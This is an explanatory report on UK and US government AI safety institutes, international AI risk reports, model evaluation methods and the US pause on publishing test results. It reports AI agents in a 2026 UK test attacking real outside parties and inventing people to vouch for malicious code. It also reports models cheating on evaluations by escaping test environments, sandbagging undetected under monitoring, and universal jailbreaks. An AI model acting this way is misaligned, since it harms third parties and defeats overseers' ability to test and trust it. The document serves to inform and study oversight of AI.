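# Government AI safety institutes and international AI risk reports: how states make risk claims official

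## The institutes, the reports and what makes a risk claim official

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test AI models and study the harms those models could cause. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023, and Japan, Canada, Singapore and several other countries now have bodies that do similar work. Over the same period, governments have backed two international reports on AI risk. One is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the other comes from a scientific panel appointed by the United Nations General Assembly. Commentators often compare both with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments.

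A statement about AI risk from one of these bodies has an official status that the same statement lacks when a company or a university makes it. A claim is official because a state body issued it, commissioned it, approved its wording or appointed its authors. None of these acts makes the claim true. They differ considerably in how much control they give the state over the content, which affects how much weight a reader should give the claim.

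### Models, evaluations and risk claims

The institutes work mainly on general-purpose AI. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks, from summarising text to writing computer code. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, describes frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so a model that qualified in 2023 no longer does.

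An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluation before a model's release is usually called pre-deployment testing. Under the British institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), evaluators were to check whether a model lowers the barriers for a human attacker, whether it could worsen social harms such as manipulation or discrimination, and how well its safeguards hold up. They would also check whether the model had abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself without their help.

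A risk claim is a statement that an AI system could cause or contribute to some harm. One example is the claim that a certain model can help a novice carry out a cyberattack. People who repeat this claim may mean quite different things. A programmer may mean only that the model writes working attack code on request. A researcher may mean that beginners who use the model succeed at break-ins where beginners without it fail, and would want to compare the two groups on the same exercise. A security agency probably cares most about whether real criminals already work this way, and how much damage they do.

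Each reading needs its own evidence, and the first could be true of a model while the second is false. It also matters whether a claim is about a model with its safeguards switched off or about the product that anyone can use, because developers train their public models to refuse many harmful requests.

### From Bletchley Park to the UN panel

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union joined the Bletchley Declaration. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern and resolved to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks. The chair's statement in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that they also agreed to support a report on the state of the science. That agreement led to the International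 AI Safety Report.

The first two institutes appeared during the summit. Rappler reported that Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, announced the American one in a speech there on 1 November. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), in *At the Direction of President Biden*, placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's first tasks included developing standards for testing AI models and giving researchers places to test them.

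Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the UK institute the next day. It took over the staff and chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months learning to evaluate models. In a press release that day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that developers would not be "marking their own homework" on safety. But the institute had no powers to enforce this promise. According to its founding paper, it is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

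The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one has changed its name twice and is now CAISSI, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows.

On 21 May 2024, six months after Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met at a second summit in Seoul. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), they stated their ambition to link such institutes in an international network. They also wrote that they meant to use assessments such as the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition did not yet exist, to guide and align their policies where appropriate. China had joined the Bletchley declaration but was not a party to the Seoul statement.

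The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. According to its mission statement (2024), the founding members were public bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Commission. They planned to share research, work towards common ways of testing models and interpreting the tests, and bring in countries at every level of development. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

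The first full edition of the International Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, which is narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues limited it to what they call emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. They say they did this partly to complement other work, including the UN panel's.

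The General Assembly established that panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel covers many more topics than the International Report, including jobs, education, human rights and culture. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

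### Four ways to make a claim official

The most direct way for a state to make a risk claim official is to issue it through one of its own bodies. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which showed that models from OpenAI could find their own way into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reported the result the next day in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute is part of a government department, so the state tested the models, wrote up the finding and decided to publish it.

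That finding concerns models working alone with their cyber safeguards disabled. No novice took part, so the test does not prove that the public product helps novices. Official status applies only to the claim the institute made, not to similar claims.

When the institute published an overview of two years of tests in December 2025, the UK government said in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that the aim was to "cut through hype and misinformation" with an authoritative picture of what the models can do.

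A government can also lend a report standing by commissioning it, without controlling or endorsing its content. The International Report is the main example in AI. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair the writing group and housed the secretariat in its own institute, but the writers had full discretion over the text. On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI systems can discover software vulnerabilities and write malicious code, and that criminals and state-associated attackers already use these systems. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. They add in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

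In an approval process, governments commit themselves to specific sentences. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988 and which now has 195 member governments. It does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess the published work on climate change in very long reports. Government delegates then go through a short summary of each report with its authors and agree on the wording line by line.

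Governments did not approve the text of either international AI report the way they approve an IPCC summary. The closest equivalent in AI is probably a summit declaration. At Bletchley in November 2023, governments jointly affirmed that they were "especially concerned" about frontier risks in cybersecurity, and they endorsed those words as fully as they endorse an IPCC summary. But a declaration has no underlying scientific report that readers could check it against. The Bletchley declaration is a good record of what governments were willing to say together, but its wording is rather weak evidence about cyberattacks.

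The last way to make a risk claim official is to appoint its authors. The General Assembly chose the 40 members of the UN panel, who serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over what went into their report. Of all these bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) comes closest to the example of the novice, warning that advanced abilities "may allow novice private actors" to misuse AI and listing cybersecurity among the fields where this could happen. Its members also state that the report does not represent the views of the United Nations. The report's official status therefore rests on who wrote it and how they were chosen, and a reader deciding how much weight to give it has to ask about the selection.

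The four overlap in practice. The International Report was commissioned, but more than 30 countries and international organisations also nominated experts to advise on it. The General Assembly both commissioned the UN panel's reports and appointed their authors. The labels are still useful because they identify when a government could have changed the outcome. For a test result that is the decision to publish, for an IPCC summary it is the meeting where delegates agree the wording, and for the UN panel's reports it was before the writing began.

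### Official status, consensus and truth

Whether a beginner can use a given AI model to break into a given network depends on the model, the beginner and the network, and no resolution or press release changes that. A claim is official because of where it came from, and an official claim can be false. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier stating that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Official recognition can also come long after the evidence. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General's report on smoking came out in 1964.

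Scientific consensus is general agreement among the experts in a field, built on accumulated evidence. It is a better guide to the truth than official status alone, because many people with different methods and rival interests have been able to look for mistakes. An institute's new test result becomes official the day it is published, before outside researchers have had much chance to check it.

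The International Report is an evidence synthesis, which means it collects and weighs existing research without asking the whole field to agree on a conclusion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors differ on some points. The UN panel's members, however, describe their report as a "broad consensus" among themselves, and add that nobody is expected to endorse every point. This agreement among 40 people may well match what AI researchers at large believe, but it isn't enough to establish that.

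The governments that set up these bodies tended to describe consensus as something that still had to be built. In 2023 the UK government wrote that its institute would "help forge scientific consensus" on AI and its risks. It also expected the report it had commissioned from Bengio to help build international consensus.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the phrase "regime of truth" for the institutions and rules by which a society decides which statements count as true. The phrase applies here because in about three years governments have built institutions whose declared purpose includes settling what counts as known about AI risk. Calling this a regime of truth does not imply that the results are right or wrong.

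UN Secretary-General António Guterres illustrated the purpose of such institutions when he launched the panel's report and told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Much of the research behind the report had been in print for some time, and any ministry could have read it. The panel added a document addressed to every member state and written by people the member states had appointed, which makes it harder for governments to claim ignorance.

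## How the UK institute turns model tests into published findings

In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best AI models answer open-ended biology questions better than people with doctorates in the subject. AISI has described nearly every step behind this finding, so a reader can follow how it was produced and see who could have stopped or slowed it.

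AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, who have priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources.

### Access by agreement

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access, which no law requires. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister for AI described testing before and after release as "voluntary collaboration" (Narayan, 2025).

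AISI's collaboration with AI companies is based on agreements. In December 2025 it listed a research partnership with Google DeepMind, along with memoranda of understanding between the UK government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, which all include commitments to work with the institute. Microsoft followed with an agreement in May 2026. Such memoranda are usually statements of intent that no court would enforce, so a company can still refuse to hand over a model, or do so too late for much testing.

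In its first months, AISI could not get early access to some developers' models, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* in 2024. A committee of MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused. In its reply, the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen voluntary collaboration, which falls short of a power to compel developers to cooperate.

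AISI still has no power to force developers to open their models for testing. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, proposed a regulator that could do so, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The next month Narayan defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, lists this missing power among ten gaps in British AI safety policy.

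Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a testing law in early December. He argued that frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it legislated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The worry is reasonable, since a company that disliked the rules could release its models in Britain late or not at all. But the voluntary system doesn't secure access either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observe in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the companies' goodwill and has already come under threat.

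AISI can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download their parameters, but it usually has to wait for their release. In February 2025 the government told the UK Parliament that AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

A developer that agrees to a test can still limit evaluators' access to the model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, says evaluators should have a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and a way to train the model further on particular tasks. Fourteen months later, AISI acknowledged that it often lacked the access needed for this further training.

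A missing model is a limited problem for the biology finding. AISI plots the best score so far, so a strong model that a company held back could make the published frontier too low, but not too high.

### From a risk area to a score

AISI chooses for itself which risks to examine. In 2024 it prioritized potentially very large harms and subjects where government has special knowledge, such as national security, and tried not to duplicate other testers' work. It also used the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report to decide which risks counted as critical, so the report helped determine what AISI would measure.

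AISI tries to connect each test to a risk model, which describes the steps by which an AI system's ability could lead to harm. If the worry is that an inexperienced person could cause harm, the test prompts should read as if such a person wrote them. To test biological knowledge, the institute uses a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions on experimental design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge.

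AISI does much of the work before the model arrives. It documents the tasks, scoring and analysis, and drafts the report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make. Its research directors and outside advisers review the plan. This leaves less room to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results, though it is a weaker check than the public registers for clinical trials.

The developer's timetable limits how thorough the tests can be. If a company plans to release a model in ten days, AISI has time only for its quickest tier, automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results look worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual work. The most thorough tier, in which experts attack the model and which sometimes includes studies of human users, can take several weeks.

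To have something to compare model scores with, AISI recruited people with doctorates or similar professional experience to answer the biology questions. They scored 38%, and the experts who answered a matching set of chemistry questions scored 48%. AISI acknowledges that such baselines depend on choices such as whether participants may use the internet, how long they have and whether they have an incentive to try hard.

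AISI then tries to draw out the model's full ability, a step it calls elicitation. Staff adjust the prompts and settings, give the model tools such as a search engine, and bypass safeguards that hide its abilities. They practise on one set of tasks and test on another to avoid tuning the model to the test tasks. In cyber tests, two weeks of work on the software around one leading model raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model stayed the same. A published score therefore reflects both the model and AISI's elicitation work.

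Another language model marks the biology answers against a rubric written by experts, and AISI calibrates its marks with scores from human experts. By 2025 the best models exceeded the human baseline by "up to 60%". This increase is relative to the baseline of 38%, so the best model earned about 61% of the marks.

### What the developer and the public see

AISI aims to report its results to the developer before release. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI can suggest changes, but the developer decides whether to make them and whether to release the model. In 2024 AISI said it did not certify models as safe because it considered the science of evaluation too young to support such a guarantee.

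The public sees less of AISI's test results than the developer does. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) combines AISI's internal results, omits the details of high-risk tasks and does not label the models or companies in its charts, so readers can't learn from it which model first beat the biologists. A New York Times reporter watched AISI's attack team get a recipe for a lethal mixture out of an AI system, and the newspaper also agreed not to name the system, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

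AISI says it left out the labels because it wanted to show trends, not rank companies. It also depends on goodwill, which gives it a motive to spare companies embarrassment. But that motive can't be decisive, because AISI published evaluations of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024 and has published many more since, some unflattering.

Ministers can also decide what becomes public. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter, which they also published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day Burnham read two passages to a committee of MPs and promised to release the rest that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors wrote that they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI abilities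 could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

The first of these statements is an expert judgement about the future, not a test result. It has the same official status as the biology finding, which is based on 280 questions.

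AISI is independent of the companies it tests, but not of the ministers it serves. It issues some announcements jointly with other parts of government, such as the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In September 2026 the chair of Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

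### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The Trends Report draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems since November 2023 and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI normally ran each task ten times per model. The table shows some of the main results.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% on average, 2025 |
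| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below, 2022 | Up to 60% above, 2025 |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

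In AISI's cyber tests, a model first completed an expert-level task in 2025, meaning one that usually requires ten or more years of experience. Models did much worse in a cyber range, a simulated network where an attacker must carry out a long series of steps. AISI published results for the first three of nine stages in one range. Models increasingly completed the easiest of the three but seldom the other two.

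AISI also estimated how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of completing it falls to 50%. That length doubled roughly every eight months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in one year and 8 in two. AISI treated eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, and in May 2026 it reported that the doubling had sped up. A doubling in task length does not imply twice as many attacks or twice as much damage.

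In one study from the biology and chemistry work, people without a scientific background wrote plans for a virology laboratory procedure, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this would mean that about 54% of the model group did. AISI adds that beginners with access to a model can succeed at hard practical laboratory work, but it cites internal studies for this and gives no success rates.

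AISI's safeguard tests found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. The increase in attack time from ten minutes to seven hours shows that some companies had made attacks much harder, at least for biological misuse. But that comparison covers only two systems, and elsewhere AISI found that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent models. More capable models were not noticeably better defended.

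AISI tested autonomy with 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. Models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

### The evaluations of 2026

AISI named models much more often in 2026. In the spring it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step attack simulations. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models. Within months of the Trends Report's publication in December, models were overcoming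 the weakness it had described.

In July AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI and the US centre, then called CAISI, also tested Kimi K3 together and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models.

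Later that month, one of AISI's own cyber exercises went wrong. It involved agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps by themselves. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, as it routinely did. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

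In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had misconfigured the task in some runs, so it appeared to the agent that no permitted solution existed, and it had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), but that figure does not establish the model's general rate of misbehaviour. Some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

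The institute's account is more credible because it had reasons to keep this quiet, but it was still investigating itself. It announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would carry out an outside review, and it promised to control internet access more tightly and monitor agents during tests.

On 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI published its finding that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

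Both results can be correct, because a model may behave better across ordinary office work and worse in the rarer situations that AISI built. OpenAI had also cautioned on 9 September that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The disagreement also matters because, as the MPs' committee warned in November, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ.

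### What weakens a result

A small set of tasks leaves a lot to chance. Suppose a model solves 10 of 20 tasks, a score of 50%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of underlying success rates that fit such a result. With a success rate p on n tasks, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 10 successes in 20 tasks, the interval is about 30% to 70%. A second model that solved 13 would have an interval of about 43% to 82%, so the results would not reliably show which model was better. With 100 successes in 200 tasks, the interval narrows to about 43% to 57%. AISI's 280 biology questions therefore give much more precise estimates than its 11 self-replication tasks.

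Running 20 tasks ten times each shows how consistently a model handles those tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would do on other tasks than 200 different tasks would be. AISI therefore calculates its standard errors across tasks rather than across individual attempts, and it warns readers not to make much of small differences. No formula corrects for the fact that the tasks are not a random sample of all the cyberattacks or experiments that people might attempt.

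A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. One concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for written reasoning about sandbagging. AISI found none, although in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. In 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated test environment. Despite the precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of a member of staff.

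AISI conceded that its monitor could miss sandbagging that a model did not write down. This caveat matters more now that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The 2025 search found no sandbagging, which is decent evidence about the models of that time but rather poor evidence about models like Astra.

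Loopholes produce the opposite error, a score that is too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers cyber tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to get the string by forbidden means. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* noted that the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet, while Claude models got around the restrictions of the test environment. The models often did not mention cheating in their reasoning, and asking them about it afterwards did not reliably reveal it.

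The institute says its staff read test records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated a published score. It can't rule out cheating that its reviewers missed, and it expects detection to get harder as models improve. One model in the study was given a task that the institute had accidentally made impossible, and it tried to reach the institute's own systems through an outside service. The institute tightened its security and published the case on 21 July. A more serious incident began four days later, and impossible tasks again contributed to it.

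The largest gap in the evidence is between performance on test tasks and real-world harm. A test network may lack the defenders, delays and costs that a criminal would face, and a person who can write a laboratory plan may not be able to carry it out. AISI accepts that performance in controlled tasks may not carry over to the real world, and in 2024 it advised against basing strong claims on automated tests alone. It tries to narrow the gap by studying human users, checking selected plans in a real laboratory and building more realistic networks.

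The institute also argues that its scores may be too low, because it often can't train the models further and limits how much computing they may use. In mid-2026 it showed that raising those limits changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. This is good evidence against the view that the tests exaggerate what a model can do, but it doesn't show how much harm would follow. Even if a model is more capable than its score suggests, attackers may still lack the skill, the materials or the wish to use it.

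## How US test results came to be withheld from the public

The US centre largely stopped publishing in 2026, while the UK institute began to name models more often. The US centre had tested models from the same companies as the UK institute, under similar voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Donald Trump told national security officials to measure the cyber abilities of advanced models using a classified benchmark.

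### From joint tests to Chinese models

In August 2024 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and the UK institute tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results. NIST's list of the centre's publications has no comparable report on a later American model up to May 2026, and public reporting on American models had declined well before anyone ordered a halt.

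Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its most prominent reports after that were about Chinese models. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out that September. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

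In May 2026 the centre gained access to more American models by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release, CIO Dive reported. It had also updated the terms of its partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Five weeks later, news broke that the centre had to stop publishing.

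### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is an example of what the public could learn from the centre. CAISI (2026) put this open-weight model about eight months behind the best publicly released American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

The centre ran nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. Staff ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. They also reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly.

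| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Translating programs into another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| School competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
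| Overall capability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

To combine the benchmarks, the centre borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The centre chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five domains equal weight. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

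The eight-month figure comes from comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5, which performed about as well and was then about eight months old. The comparison covers only released models, and American companies may have had stronger ones in-house.

The result depends heavily on which tests the centre chose. DeepSeek's model matched its rivals in mathematics, where every model scored close to full marks, and beat Opus 4.6 on one of the two science tests. Most of the gap comes from the cyber, program-translation and abstract reasoning tests. Outsiders can't rerun the program-translation test, because the centre wrote the tasks and keeps them private. For the cyber score of 32%, the centre ran only some of the puzzles and estimated the rest with its statistical model.

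These are fair reasons to treat eight months as a rough figure, and readers can raise them only because the centre published its method. The centre also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. It would probably have left this out if it only wanted to make a Chinese rival look bad, as a reader might suspect because it belongs to a department that promotes American industry.

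### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, lists Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials who gave the instruction. The pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order on AI security. Officials had grown worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

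The centre could continue testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials thought the executive order assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the instruction.

Three weeks later a Republican senator, Ted Budd, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre resume publishing as far as possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He did not object to the role of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, and praised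 its expertise in cybersecurity.

Despite the halt, CAISI released its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, nine days after finishing it. The centre judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of an American model released about six months earlier, and its cyber abilities to those of one released about four months earlier. The UK institute's cyber tests had found a gap of four to seven months for open-weight models, so the two governments' results roughly agree.

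The report also gives scores for American models, even though fear of what such models can do had reportedly led to the halt. One test measured how far each model could get in turning 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. The centre tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off.

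The centre's joint finding with the UK institute on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also became public that summer. The instruction may have applied only to reviews of American models, or officials may have made exceptions for Chinese ones. Outsiders can't tell which, because the administration has not published the instruction. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press was still saying that it had stopped publishing.

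### Executive Order 14409

Trump had signed the executive order on 2 June, a week before the Journal's report. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models within 60 days. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, but the order does not mention the centre.

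The same process sets a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

Under the order, agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Budd took this to mean that the director decides when to share results, while the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, thought it meant deciding which models count as covered. The wording allows both readings. If Budd's is correct, the NSA also controls what outside researchers learn.

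A developer can then join a voluntary framework, under which it asks the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences. The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as a review before public release.

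According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The final order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Companies soon had reason to doubt how voluntary their cooperation was. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and suspended access to both worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. It had acted under export law rather than the new order, but a developer deciding whether to join the framework would have known that the government could use other powers.

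### One official sets the standard and applies it

In October the Federation of American Scientists objected, in Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. No outside party with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors in the benchmark. The order also has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can check whether the government has chosen them fairly.

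Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, work mainly for the government and already have secure buildings and staff who can do this work. They do not depend on money from AI companies, so they have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

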